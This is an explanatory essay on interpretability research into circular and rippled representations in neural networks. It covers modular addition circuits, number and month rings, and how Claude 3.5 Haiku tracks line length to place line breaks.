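Two visible "numbers" may also be pieces of the same number. The tokenizer splits numbers above 999 into chunks, so 482915 and a four-digit year each take two tokens. The two halves of a year are never visible together under a limit of one, but they can be under a limit of two. Part of the gain from 45.0 to 53.0 may therefore come from reading ordinary dates.

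The swapped numbers have a similar problem. Fu and colleagues intended this condition to keep the relations between numbers and remove their relation to the text, but the swap keeps only the numbers' order, not their spacing. Two numbers that were side by side in the original document may end up in different sentences, and the two halves of a year may replace a price and a page reference. The kappa of 28.8 therefore probably understates what the model can learn from relations between numbers. The condition also doesn't remove arithmetic completely, since the numbers in "3 + 4 = 7" can still appear in that order without the signs between them.

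The kappas from the text (45.0) and the other numbers (28.8) add up to 73.8, less than the original 85.4. The shortfall isn't evidence of a calculation, because kappas don't have to add up, even for separate sources of information, and the swap did more damage than intended. It may mean only that the text helps the model to interpret the relation between two numbers, as "between" and "and" do in a range.

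The course of training doesn't settle the question either. In the original model, readability rose smoothly from the start. Small networks trained on modular addition often memorise their examples first and then improve suddenly, but Fu and colleagues also saw smooth improvement in models trained only to add numbers of up to nine digits. They report that the original model later learned addition faster than the one trained on redrawn numbers, but this is evidence of how useful the embeddings are and only weak evidence of where they came from.

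To separate the effects of calculation from those of co-occurrence, an experimenter would have to change only the arithmetic in the training text, keeping the amount of text and the number of visible numerals the same. One way would be to swap totals of similar size and roundness between tables. The sums would then be wrong, but the numbers would keep most of their ordinary associations. If last digits became much harder to read from a model trained on this text, that would be good evidence for the task account.

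### The missing experiment on months and weekdays

No published experiment appears to have scrambled the names of months or weekdays in a language model's training text and then checked for the ring. In one of the closest studies, Gupta and colleagues took snippets of web text that ended in a weekday and replaced that day with each of the other six. The surrounding text moved all seven points together without rotating them around the ring. They used models that were already trained, so the result concerns how stable the ring is, not how training produced it.

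*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) describes a way of scrambling training text that would suit this question. The method replaces each content word with a random word of the same part of speech, which keeps word frequencies and the order of parts of speech. The study compared the resulting models with recordings of brain activity and did not look for circles.

The equivalent of redrawing the numbers for months would be to replace every month name with a random one. "Ski" would then appear near August as often as near December, after adjusting for how common each month is. Under both accounts, the ring should disappear, because the replacement would also ruin every sentence that calculates with months. To tell the accounts apart, an experimenter could add correct month sums to the scrambled text, with all 144 combinations of starting month and interval equally common, so that the order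 of the months could not be recovered from pair counts alone. An ordered ring in a model trained on this text would support the task account. The absence of a ring would be evidence against that account only if the model had learned to do the sums.

The opposite test might not require any new training, because suitable models may already exist. In 2021, Sinha and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden words, on sentences with shuffled words. Shuffling keeps nearly all the information about which words appear together but destroys most of the grammar. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) examined one of these models and could recover at most 9 per cent of the grammatical links between words, compared with 82 per cent for an ordinary BERT model. On the statistical account, the shuffled model should still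 have a ring of months. The task account is harder to test this way, because shuffling does not fully remove calendar arithmetic. If "May" is hidden in "Two months after March is May" and the words are shuffled, a model can no longer tell whether to count forwards or backwards, but it can still narrow the answer down to January or May.

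## Circles learned from arithmetic without any text

Researchers have often trained small networks on modular addition and nothing else. The network receives two numbers and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by a fixed number, the modulus. Every pair of inputs is equally likely, so a table of how often numbers appear together contains no circle. Many of these networks still represent the numbers as points on circles, which is the best evidence that circular features come from the tasks a model must perform. Nobody has yet done the equivalent with months by training a model to learn their order from sums alone.

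### Adding by rotating

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. The network's inputs were arbitrary labels without digits, so they gave no indication that 8 comes after 7. It trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and the pairs left out formed no circular pattern.

The trained network represents each number on several circles. On a circle of frequency *k*, the number *n* lies at an angle of 360*kn*/*p* degrees, where *p* is the modulus, so the numbers from 0 to *p* − 1 go round *k* times. The embeddings supply the cosine and sine of each input's angle. With $w = 2\pi k/p$, the later layers combine them by the angle-addition formulas:

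$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\,\cos wb + \cos wa\,\sin wb.$$

For 8 + 6 modulo 12 with *k* = 1, the number 8 is at 240 degrees, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 is at 180 degrees, with coordinates (−1, 0). The formulas give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, which put the sum at 60 degrees, the position of 2. Adding 6 is a rotation by 180 degrees, the same rotation that takes August to February on the ring of months.

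Finally, the network gives each candidate answer *c* a score of $\cos w(a+b-c)$. In the example, 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8 scores −1. With 113 numbers on the circle, the nearest wrong answer would score 0.998, almost as much as the right one. The network widens this gap by adding the scores from five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is 8 too high lies next to the right one on the circle of frequency 14 and scores 0.998 there, but if all five circles counted equally, its total would be 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

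A sum of five such cosines explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss substantially, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70 per cent. These results show directly, without inference from the circles' shape, that the network calculates with them.

### Memorising the sums instead

The network soon got every training sum right by memorising them, but still failed on most sums it had not seen, so fitting the training data did not require circles. Its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. The circles had formed earlier, between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while the training loss stayed flat.

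The total size of the weights fell during that period. Nanda and colleagues conclude that weight decay probably drove the change, because computing sums by rotation takes smaller weights than memorising some 3,800 of them. The change never occurred in their networks without weight decay or another form of regularisation. So the need to answer correctly is not enough to produce a circle, and training must also favour an economical method.

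Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that a switch from memorising examples to a more compact solution is hard to explain if models only count how often sequences occur. The argument works for modular addition, where the final algorithm is known. The delay before generalising matters less, since *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) found that networks that generalised suddenly and networks that improved steadily both learned neurons that respond mostly to one frequency. A measure of this concentration on one frequency averaged 0.43 for the sudden learners and 0.53 for the steady ones.

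### The pizza algorithm

A network can also use a circle without multiplying coordinates. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and found a second algorithm that starts from the same circular embeddings. They call this algorithm the pizza, because it works inside the circle, and call Nanda and colleagues' method the clock.

The pizza algorithm averages the two input points. In the example modulo 12, the points for 8 and 6 are at 240 and 180 degrees, and their midpoint is at 210 degrees, 0.87 from the centre. Other pairs that sum to 2 have midpoints on the same line through the centre. For 7 and 7 the midpoint is again at 210 degrees, and for 1 and 1 it is at 30. Doubling either angle gives 60 degrees, the position of 2. The MLP does the doubling, and the score for an answer *c* is

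$$\Big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\,\cos w(a+b-c).$$

The doubling needs only absolute values, which an MLP with ReLU units can compute easily. Zhong and colleagues listed the MLP's outputs for every input and confirmed that the doubling happens. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) later examined the MLP's internals and explained its role as a kind of numerical integration.

The first factor in the formula causes a problem when two numbers lie opposite each other on the circle. On a circle of 12 numbers, the midpoint of 4 and 10 is at the centre, and so is the midpoint of 5 and 11. The midpoint therefore has no direction that could distinguish the two sums, which should be 2 and 4. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but pairs that are nearly opposite cause the same problem. In one of Zhong and colleagues' networks, a single circle gave 32.8 per cent accuracy and three gave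 91.4 per cent.

That network had three more circles that seemed suited to the difficult pairs but contributed little to its answers. Zhong and colleagues suspect that these circles formed early to make up for the other circles' weakness, and stayed visible after weight decay removed most of their influence. If they are right, even a network trained only on arithmetic can contain circles it no longer needs.

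Circular embeddings were also less common than the famous examples suggest. Only 34 per cent of one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy met Zhong and colleagues' criterion for circularity. The figures were 10, 12 and 6 per cent for networks with two, three and four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or in three-dimensional curves. The criterion was strict because the first four principal components together had to match pure waves almost perfectly, and an embedding that mixed two frequencies in one component would fail. Still, it is wrong to predict from the task alone that every network that adds will have a clean circle in its embeddings.

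Later work has looked for what the different solutions have in common. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes that clock and pizza networks compute the same map by different intermediate steps. The map takes a pair of angles, which describes a point on a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut), and adds them to give a point on a circle. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that every training run from random starting weights produced wave-shaped weights, with a single frequency for each neuron. These results support the prediction that numbers will have a periodic code somewhere in the network, which is weaker than predicting a visible circle.

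### Why waves beat other solutions

A network that adds correctly must have features that depend on the sum, but these features need not be waves. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) measures the share of variation in a hidden layer that depends only on *a* + *b*. It calls this share the Fourier fraction, because waves can be combined to form any function of the sum. Detectors that are each active for only one answer can be combined to form the same functions, so a layer made up of them would have a Fourier fraction of 1 even though none of its features would be waves.

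In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) use the margin to explain why training favours waves. A network's margin is the smallest gap, across all inputs, between the score of the right answer and that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. Larger weights increase the margin, so a fair comparison holds the total size of the weights fixed. An earlier theorem shows that, as the penalty on large weights shrinks towards zero, the best possible network under that penalty has the largest margin for its total weight size.

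They studied a network with one hidden layer, in which each neuron's output has the form $(u_a + v_b)^2\,w_c$. Here $u_a$ and $v_b$ are the neuron's weights for the two inputs, and $w_c$ is its weight for the answer *c*. If the layer has at least 4(*p* − 1) neurons and the training data include every pair, then in every maximum-margin solution each neuron uses only one frequency, and every frequency is used by at least one neuron. For *p* = 113, the condition is at least 448 neurons, and the solution uses all 56 frequencies.

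The preference for single frequencies comes from the part of the neuron's output that helps the right answer:

$$\sum_{a,b} u_a\,v_b\,w_{a+b} = \frac1p\sum_k \overline{\hat u_k}\;\overline{\hat v_k}\;\hat w_k.$$

The hats stand for the strength and phase of each list of weights at frequency *k*, and the bars reverse the phase. Each frequency contributes a product of three strengths. Suppose the squared strengths in each list must add up to 1. A neuron that puts all its weight on one frequency has a total of 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If it splits its weight equally between two frequencies, each strength falls to 0.71, each product falls to 0.35, and the total falls to 0.71.

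Using all the frequencies gives every wrong answer the same low score. For *p* = 113, the 56 cosines sum to 56 for the right answer and −0.5 for every wrong one. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) had already presented a hand-constructed solution of this type. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the margin result to sums of more than two numbers, and reports the predicted wave-shaped weights in a network that adds four numbers modulo 47.

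Morwani and colleagues also construct a network that fits all the data without using such concentrated frequencies. It has a smaller margin, so their theory explains why training would move away from it. However, the theorem describes the network with the largest possible margin and does not prove that training finds it. The theorem also applies to a network without learned embeddings and predicts 56 frequencies, whereas Nanda and colleagues' transformer used five.

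McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, explain the smaller number. They found that networks with learned embeddings or more than one hidden layer use a few frequencies instead of all of them. They also proved that a few are enough. By their formula, four randomly chosen frequencies for *p* = 113 give at least a 50% chance that the right answer's score exceeds every wrong answer's score by more than a tenth of the right answer's score. Doubling the modulus raises the number of frequencies required by only about 0.6. In their experiments, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

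### The order around the circle

The numbers on these networks' circles are usually not in counting order. On the frequency-14 circle in Nanda and colleagues' network, the neighbours of 0 are 8 and 105, because each step of 1 covers 14/113 of a turn, so eight steps make almost one full turn.

Modular addition does not favor counting order. Multiplying every number by 5 modulo 12 changes 8 to 4, leaves 6 as it is and changes 2 to 10. The sum 8 + 6 = 2 becomes 4 + 6 = 10, which is also correct, and the same holds for all 144 sums. If the inputs are arbitrary labels and the starting weights are random, nothing in training distinguishes the original numbering from the new one.

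Language models put the months in calendar order, as Karkada and colleagues' theory predicts. This order is harder to explain with the task account. A network that learned the months only from a balanced set of month sums would be as likely to build a full circle with January between June and August as one with January between December and February, because both work equally well for adding. People usually add small numbers of months, which could favor calendar order under the task account, but that habit also shows up in the pair counts.

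### Statistics of three numbers at a time

Pair counts cannot produce the circles in modular addition, but defenders of the statistical account can point to counts of triples. Each example is a triple of two inputs, *a* and *b*, and their sum, *c*. Adding 3 to *a*, 4 to *b* and 7 to *c* turns every correct sum into another correct sum. The full set of triples therefore has a symmetry much like the one that produces the ring of months.

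This reply is stronger than it first appears. Write the data as a three-way table, with a 1 wherever *c* is the right answer for *a* and *b* and a 0 elsewhere. Then

$$M_{abc} = \frac1p\sum_{k=0}^{p-1} e^{2\pi i k a/p}\;e^{2\pi i k b/p}\;e^{-2\pi i k c/p}.$$

Each term is a product of three waves, one for each number. By Kruskal's theorem on three-way tables, this sum is essentially the only way to write the table as a sum of *p* products. A method that compressed this table would therefore find the Fourier features, just as compressing a table of word pairs finds the ring of months.

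The reply works only without the claim about simple statistics. Anyone who knows the three-way table knows how to add, so circles that come from the table come from the addition rule. Modular multiplication makes the distinction clearer, because its inputs can have exactly the same pair counts as the inputs for addition. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* predicts that multiplication also produces a circle, but with the numbers in a different order. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. A network that places the numbers on a circle in that order can multiply by adding angles. The number 3 is then at 60 degrees, 2 is at 120, and their product, 6, is at 180.

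The table of triples is also not enough to produce a ring. Nanda and colleagues' network was trained on the same triples throughout, but for the first 1,400 passes it memorised them without using the frequencies it later relied on. In this way triples are like word pairs, which produce a ring only in a system that has to compress them.

### Addition of ordinary numbers

These networks, trained on addition modulo 113, don't show whether everyday addition would have the same effect. Fu and colleagues trained transformers of about 300 million parameters only on sums of the form *a* + *b* = *c*. They used two optimizers, Muon and AdamW, with two random seeds for each.

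In one version, the numbers had up to nine digits, and the tokenizer split them into groups of up to three. Both optimizers produced embeddings from which residues modulo 2, 5 and 10 could be read almost perfectly. The circular probe identified the last digit correctly for 84 per cent of the numbers held back for testing.

In the other version, neither the inputs nor their sum exceeded 999, so every number was a single token. The models saw about 500,000 different sums roughly a thousand times each. Residues could be read from these models only at close to chance accuracy, and the circular probe got 11 per cent of last digits right, where guessing would get 10. The frequency spectra changed with the optimizer and the random seed. The model trained with AdamW learned to add unseen numbers with one seed but not with the other, so a model can learn ordinary addition without developing readable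 residues.

Longer numbers make the difference because each output token has to wrap round. Consider 482,915 + 136,250 = 619,165. The last groups, 915 and 250, add up to 1,165, but the model has to write 165 and carry 1. The first groups then give 482 + 136 + 1 = 619. In general, an output token is

$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 1000,$$

where $\gamma_i$ is a carry of 0 or 1. Learning to add long numbers therefore includes learning to add modulo 1,000. When the sum never exceeds 999, nothing wraps round, and a model can treat the numbers as lengths on a line.

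Fu and colleagues tested the role of the tokenizer by training models on six-digit addition with two different tokenizers. The one that splits numbers into groups of three digits produced the usual spikes and readable residues, while the one that gives most six-digit numbers a single token produced neither. This agrees with their explanation, but the second tokenizer also needs up to a thousand times as many number tokens, each of which appears much less often in training, so the embeddings may simply have had too little training. Nanda and colleagues' numbers were also single tokens and still formed circles, and their task shares with addition in three-digit groups a sum that wraps round.

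Wrapping round at 1,000 does not explain why the residues are those modulo 2, 5 and 10. A circle that the numbers from 0 to 999 go round seven times, with a period of about 143, also suits addition modulo 1,000, but nobody could read the last digit from it. Fu and colleagues argue that the output task pushes the embeddings, which also score the output tokens, towards high power at period 1,000, and hence towards some power at every period that divides 1,000. But by their definition, with 1,000 numbers, the total power at period 1,000 includes every frequency except zero. It is therefore high for any embeddings that differ enough from one another, even if they have no power at period 10. Their theorem also shows that the last digit can be unreadable even when there is power at period 10.

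Addition in groups of three digits also can't easily explain the readable remainders for 3, 7 and 9 in DeepSeek-V3, because 1,000 is not a multiple of any of them.

### Other number bases

Fu and colleagues compared models that added numbers of up to six digits in bases 10, 15 and 16. As the task account predicts, the readable residues in base 10 were again those modulo 2, 5 and 10, and in base 15 they were those modulo 3, 5 and 15.

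Base 16 did not fit the pattern, because the probes stayed at chance even though adding in base 16 also requires digits to wrap round. Fu and colleagues explain this with the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, a remainder after division by 10 is equivalent to a pair of remainders, one for 2 and one for 5, so a model can solve these two smaller problems separately and combine the answers. The same works for 15, with 3 and 5. The factors must be coprime, meaning that they share no factor other than 1. Since 16 is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, it does not split in this way, and they suggest that training puts too little pressure on the model to learn the smaller remainders.

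A network can learn circles even when the modulus has no coprime factors. Nanda and colleagues used the prime modulus 113, and their network placed the numbers on five circles. McCracken and colleagues also trained networks on moduli that are powers of two, including 64 and 256, and found the same logarithmic growth in the number of frequencies. They conclude that the modulus has little effect on what a network learns.

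The explanation is also hard to reconcile with how models handle odd and even numbers. In base 16 as in base 10, whether a sum is odd depends only on whether each input is odd, not on coprime factors. In Fu and colleagues' nine-digit experiment, the arithmetic for each token is modulo 1,000, which splits into the coprime factors 8 and 125. To tell odd from even there, a model has to extract the remainder modulo 2 from the remainder modulo 8. The model in base 16 could have done the same with a power of two, but evidently did not.

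Part of the conflict may come from the measurements. A probe can read a residue from a circle only if the circle's period divides the modulus, but a circle used for modular addition can have almost any frequency. Suppose each token holds three base-16 digits, and the 4,096 possible numbers go round a circle 1,001 times. This circle wraps round correctly, but numbers with the same last digit are scattered all the way round it, so a probe for that digit would fail. The base-16 model might therefore have circles that the probes cannot detect. The paper's main text describes the spectrum as having peaks at arbitrary frequencies, which would suggest such circles, but a figure caption describes it as having no spikes, which would not.

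The base-16 model may also have failed to learn addition. Fu and colleagues give its spectrum and probe scores but not its accuracy, so we cannot treat the missing residues as evidence against the task account. Even if the model adds perfectly, we still do not know why models in bases 10 and 15 learn periods that divide the base when other frequencies would also work. Training models in more bases could test the role of coprime factors. If Fu and colleagues' explanation is right, remainders modulo 3 and 4 should be readable in base 12, but remainders modulo 3 should not be readable in base 9.

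## Tracking the length of a line

A network doing modular addition receives the numbers it has to add, but a model that has to break lines at a fixed width must first work out the character count itself. Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. Their study is the best evidence for the task account from a model trained on ordinary text, although it explains the count better than it explains the rippled curve on which the count lies.

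### Deciding whether the next word fits

One of their prompts has a limit of 50 characters per line, and its unfinished last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The next word should be "aluminum", which needs ten more characters, including the space before it and the full stop after it. It doesn't fit, and Haiku gives a line break a probability of 0.79. If the prompt asks about element 50 instead, the next word should be "tin", which fits, so the line should continue.

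The prompt doesn't include the line-length limit. Its two finished lines have 49 and 47 characters, and adding the next word to the first would have made it 53, so the limit must be between 49 and 52. The model therefore has to estimate the limit from earlier lines, subtract the number of characters in the current line, and compare the result with the length of a word that hasn't been written yet.

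### Adding up the characters

Haiku's embeddings contain information about the length of each token. The average embeddings for each token length from 1 to 14 characters lie roughly on a circle, with a ripple in the third dimension.

Attention heads then turn the lengths into a running count. Each layer has several heads working in parallel, and each head reads from some earlier tokens and writes a result at the current one. Gurnee and colleagues describe one head in the first layer. For about the first four tokens of a line, it attends to the preceding line break, and its output favours counts of 5 to 20. Later in the line, it attends to the last four to eight tokens, and its output starts from a count of about 40, roughly the total length of eight average tokens. Shorter tokens move the output towards 10 to 35, and longer ones move it up.

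Other heads make similar estimates at other distances from the line break. Combined predictions from the five most important heads in the first layer explain 93% of the variation in the count (R² = 0.93). Eleven heads in the first two layers explain 97%.

The count lies on a curve because several heads produce it together. Each first-layer head moves the activation along a nearly straight line. If one head's output changes mainly between counts of 0 and 20, and another's between 20 and 40, their sum moves in one direction and then another. With several heads, the path bends repeatedly. Second-layer heads take this curve as input and add more bends, which separate nearby counts better. The heads affect the count about four times as much as the MLPs do, so the researchers left the MLPs out of this analysis.

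A dictionary of features, like those sparse autoencoders learn, divides the curve into ten overlapping stretches. One feature is active for counts of about 35 to 55 and another for 45 to 65, and two features are active at once for most counts. The stretches widen as the count rises.

Haiku's count is approximate. For counts spread evenly from 1 to 150, the linear probe's R² of 0.985 corresponds to a typical error of about 5 characters. A classifier that Gurnee and colleagues trained to pick the exact count had the same typical error.

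### Rotating one curve against another

At each line break, Haiku represents the length of the line that just ended on a curve much like the one for the running count. The two curves lie in mostly different directions of the residual stream. Even when the count and the line length are equal, the vectors representing them have a cosine similarity of only about 0.25.

The weights of some heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, rotate the curves so that each count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. How strongly a head attends from one token to another depends on the inner product of two vectors, one computed from each token, so a boundary head attends most strongly to the previous line break when the count is slightly below the width. If the difference is 5, for example, this happens at a count of 45 in text with 50-character lines and at 95 in text with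 100-character lines.

The same weights work for both widths because a given rotation adds the same number of characters anywhere on the curve. Adding 5 characters is a rotation of 12 degrees on a circle with a period of 150 characters, and 24 degrees on a circle with a period of 75.

One boundary head is not enough to distinguish how many characters remain, because the first head's output is about the same with 5 characters remaining as with 17. Two other heads in the same layer respond at different distances from the limit, and the sum of all three outputs traces a two-dimensional curve on which 5 and 17 are far apart.

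Haiku's later layers represent the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next token in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the token fits from cases where it doesn't. When this boundary was used to score positions in real text, a random position with a line break scored higher than a random position without one 91 per cent of the time. Some errors occur because Haiku's prediction of the next word is uncertain.

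### Changing the count inside the model

Gurnee and colleagues first tested this account by erasing the main directions of the count curve at one early layer. The loss rose sharply where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere.

They then replaced the count in the "aluminum" prompt by subtracting the average activation for the true count and adding the average for another, at the last two tokens and in three early layers. Haiku's prediction of a line break changed with the new count. Replacing only the six-dimensional part that contains the curve also changed the prediction, as did replacing the representation of the characters remaining.

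In a third test, the researchers changed the text rather than the activations. Some of the heads that find the previous line break also attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in records of changes to computer code. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the prompt, these heads attended partly to it, and Haiku stopped predicting the line break correctly. They also tried 180 two-character strings. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately, and the few that lowered it a lot were mainly code symbols. Strings that drew more attention away from the previous line break tended to disrupt the prediction more.

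### A quantity that no token names

These results fit the task account much better than the results on months do. No token means "42 characters so far", and "called" has the same embedding at the end of a line as at the beginning. Word embeddings therefore cannot contain a equivalent for character counts of the ring of months, which is the best evidence for the statistical account. A network can represent the count only by combining all the tokens since the last line break.

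The first intervention also shows what the count is mainly for. Haiku has one related use for it, predicting the first word of the next line. If a line ended with nine characters to spare, the next word is probably long, because a short word would have fit. Both uses depend on the same rule about line width.

All this evidence comes from a finished model. The closest thing to a comparison of training texts is T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), which repeated part of the work on openly available models. On 1,000 web documents with a limit of 150 characters per line, the largest GPT-2 model predicted 19.7 per cent of the line breaks, while the smaller Pythia-410m predicted 63.8 per cent. T-Tech suggests that the difference comes from the training data and how much formatted text they contain.

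A linear probe for the character count reached an R² of 0.72 in Pythia-410m but only 0.36 in GPT-2, where the curve was also less regular. GPT-2 has a ring of months although it can't add months, but for character counts it lacks both a clear curve and the ability to use one, as the task account predicts. However, Pythia and GPT-2 learned from different text, so GPT-2 may have had no need for a count and seen no statistics that could have produced one.

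Pythia-160m and the larger Pythia-410m were trained on the same text. Pythia-160m predicted only 36.1 per cent of the line breaks, but T-Tech's probes could read its character count as easily as Pythia-410m's. The smaller model may have failed at a later step, such as guessing the next word. The probes also can't distinguish the number of characters so far from the number remaining, because the two always added up to 150, the limit for every line. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the line width.

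### Needing a count and needing a curve

To predict line breaks, a model must track the length of the current line, but it isn't obvious that it must represent that count as a rippled curve. Gurnee and colleagues explain the ripples as a compromise between using few dimensions and keeping different counts distinguishable.

Suppose neighbouring counts must be one unit apart for later layers to distinguish them despite noise. On a straight line starting at zero, the vector for a count of 150 would have to be 150 units long. This is impractical because each layer rescales its input, and such a long vector would leave everything else too small to use. If the counts go once round a circle, every vector needs a length of only 24. With three circles, which the counts go round once, twice and three times respectively, the length falls to 11, but this uses six dimensions. Giving each count its own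 perpendicular direction would reduce the length to 0.7 but use 150 dimensions.

If the counts go round some of the circles more times, a shorter vector can keep neighbouring counts apart, but some distant counts end up close together. For example, if the counts go round the three circles once, ten times and twenty times, a vector of length 1.9 is enough to keep neighbours one unit apart. Counts that differ by 15 are then only 0.68 apart, so the model would confuse 40 with 55 more easily than with 41.

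The compromise also produces the ringing in the similarities between counts. For example, if twelve values lie around a circle and each should have a similarity of 0.5 to its two neighbors and 0 to all the others, an exact arrangement takes eleven dimensions. With fewer dimensions, the best approximation keeps the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, as in the season example. The table gives the resulting cosine similarities.

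| Steps apart | 11 dimensions | 7 dimensions | 5 dimensions | 3 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.09 | −0.11 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.06 | −0.16 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| 6 | 0 | −0.07 | 0.15 | −0.30 |

With five dimensions, the similarity falls below zero and then becomes positive again on the far side of the circle. With three dimensions, it only falls, but neighbouring values are so similar that they are hard to tell apart.

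Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern in a physical simulation. They placed 100 points on the surface of a six-dimensional sphere and made each point attract its six nearest neighbours on either side and repel all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve, and the similarity between points oscillated twice with distance along it. On an ordinary sphere, the points formed a curve like the seam of a baseball.

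The researchers call such curves optimal, but the best curve depends on which similarities one specifies. They set the simulation's range of attraction to match the error of their probes on Haiku, so the simulation assumes the model's precision and doesn't show that predicting line breaks requires it.

Their other argument for a curve is that a boundary head can rotate it. If the count and the width each lay on a line, their inner product would grow with both instead of peaking when they were nearly equal. This explains why boundary heads work better with curves, but a model could detect the limit in another way. A head that always attends to the previous line break could copy the width from there to the current token, and later weights could subtract the count. That would work with straight lines if they were precise enough, so the argument about precision matters more.

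Rotation also constrains the curve's shape, because a single linear map has to move every count forward by the same amount. Most rippled curves, including those from the simulation, don't allow this, but a curve made of Fourier features does, and Haiku's does at least approximately.

### Ripples from word statistics

Karkada and colleagues cite the character-count curve as one of the examples that motivated their theory, which explains ripples as the faster waves that appear when co-occurrence depends only on distance. Their mathematics is almost the same as that of Gurnee and colleagues. In the table of twelve values, the similarities also depend only on distance, and the eigenvectors are again sines and cosines. But Karkada and colleagues treat the similarities as properties of the text, while Gurnee and colleagues treat them as what the model needs to distinguish counts.

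The theorem does not cover character counts, because they do not appear as words in the text. To apply it, someone would have to print the running count after every word in the training text. The label "42" would then appear near "47" much more often than near "120", and how often two labels appeared near each other would depend mostly on the difference between them. Embeddings for these labels would probably form a rippled curve. In real text, a model has to calculate the counts before it can learn anything from how they occur together.

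The theorem might apply more directly to token lengths, since each token has a fixed length and its own embedding. Short words are generally more common than long ones, and in text with a line limit, long words appear more often just after a line break, so simple counts contain some information about length. The circle of token lengths in Haiku's embeddings could come from these counts, or the model could have learned it because the heads that add up the characters need it. No published experiment appears to have tested which explanation is correct.

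A broader version of the statistical account could still explain the shape of the count curve. A line break is about equally likely after positions with counts of 42 and 43, so a network that predicts the next token may give them similar vectors. Compressing those similarities would produce ripples. But this regularity is the line-break rule, which a model can learn only by counting.

The ringing in Haiku doesn't settle the dispute either, because it is a sign of compression, whatever the source of the similarities. In Karkada and colleagues' theorem, an embedding with enough dimensions reproduces the word scores exactly, so if those scores fall steadily with distance, the similarities between the vectors do too. The curve still ripples when plotted, because it contains faster waves, but the similarities don't rebound. A rebound appears when there are too few dimensions for all the waves,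 as in the table.

Neither explanation accounts for the widening of Haiku's features. If similarity depended only on the difference between two counts, the features would be equally wide everywhere. A need for precision would not explain the widening either, since an error of five characters is as bad near a limit of 120 as near a limit of 40. The simplest explanation is that Haiku estimates the count by adding up tokens, so its errors accumulate along the line.

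### Other counts, and training on the shape

If counting tasks generally produce rippled curves, other counts should have them too. Gurnee and colleagues found ringing and the baseball-seam shape for both row and column numbers in tables in Haiku. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) examined bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B. Bracket depth and table columns formed clean curves that were already organised in the embeddings. Table rows and indentation, which require combining information from several positions, took up two to four dimensions, and attention heads built their shapes. The size of a number had no clean curve, although a linear probe could read it well.

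This is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that adding up information across a text leads to a neat curve. Bassi and Tomar measured dimensions by applying PCA to the average activation for each value, and by that measure Haiku's character count has about six dimensions even though it is a single curve. Their grouping is also questionable, because they treat bracket depth as something a model can determine from the current token, when it depends on all the earlier brackets.

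In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tried to improve line-breaking in Llama-3.1-8B by training a small set of added weights to move its representation of the count towards an ideal helix. The model's average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, even though this training never scored its predictions of line breaks. Ordinary training on those predictions reduced the error to 4.6.

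This is good evidence that Llama uses its count, but weaker evidence that it needs a helix. Todd and colleagues had to use each token's true count to place it on the helix, so the training supplied accurate counts as well as a shape. An experimenter could separate the effects of the counts and the shape by using the same counts but training the model towards a straight line, or towards a helix with the counts in random order.

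An experiment on the origin of the ripples would have to start from an untrained model. It could use versions of the same documents that differ only in their line breaks, so the counts of word pairs would be identical. In one version, every line in a document would have the same length limit. In another, each line would have its own random limit between 60 and 100 characters, so a model would gain little from distinguishing a count of 71 from 72. If the ripples come from the need for precision, the model trained on the second version should have wider features and a smoother curve. If word pairs determine the shape, the two models' curves should look the same. A third version without line breaks would test whether anything else in the text leads a model to count characters.

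## Whether models compute with the circles they have

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, attention heads rotate the character-count curve to find the end of a line. The ring of months and the number helix look just as suited to rotation. To test whether models use them that way, researchers have altered them and checked how the answers change. Several models add numbers using the circles of the helix. Llama-3.1-8B also uses these number circles, rather than the month ring, to add months.

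### Moving a weekday around its circle

Engels and colleagues changed the weekday and month circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, close to Mistral's performance. Neither model could do plain modular addition, such as 5 + 3 modulo 7.

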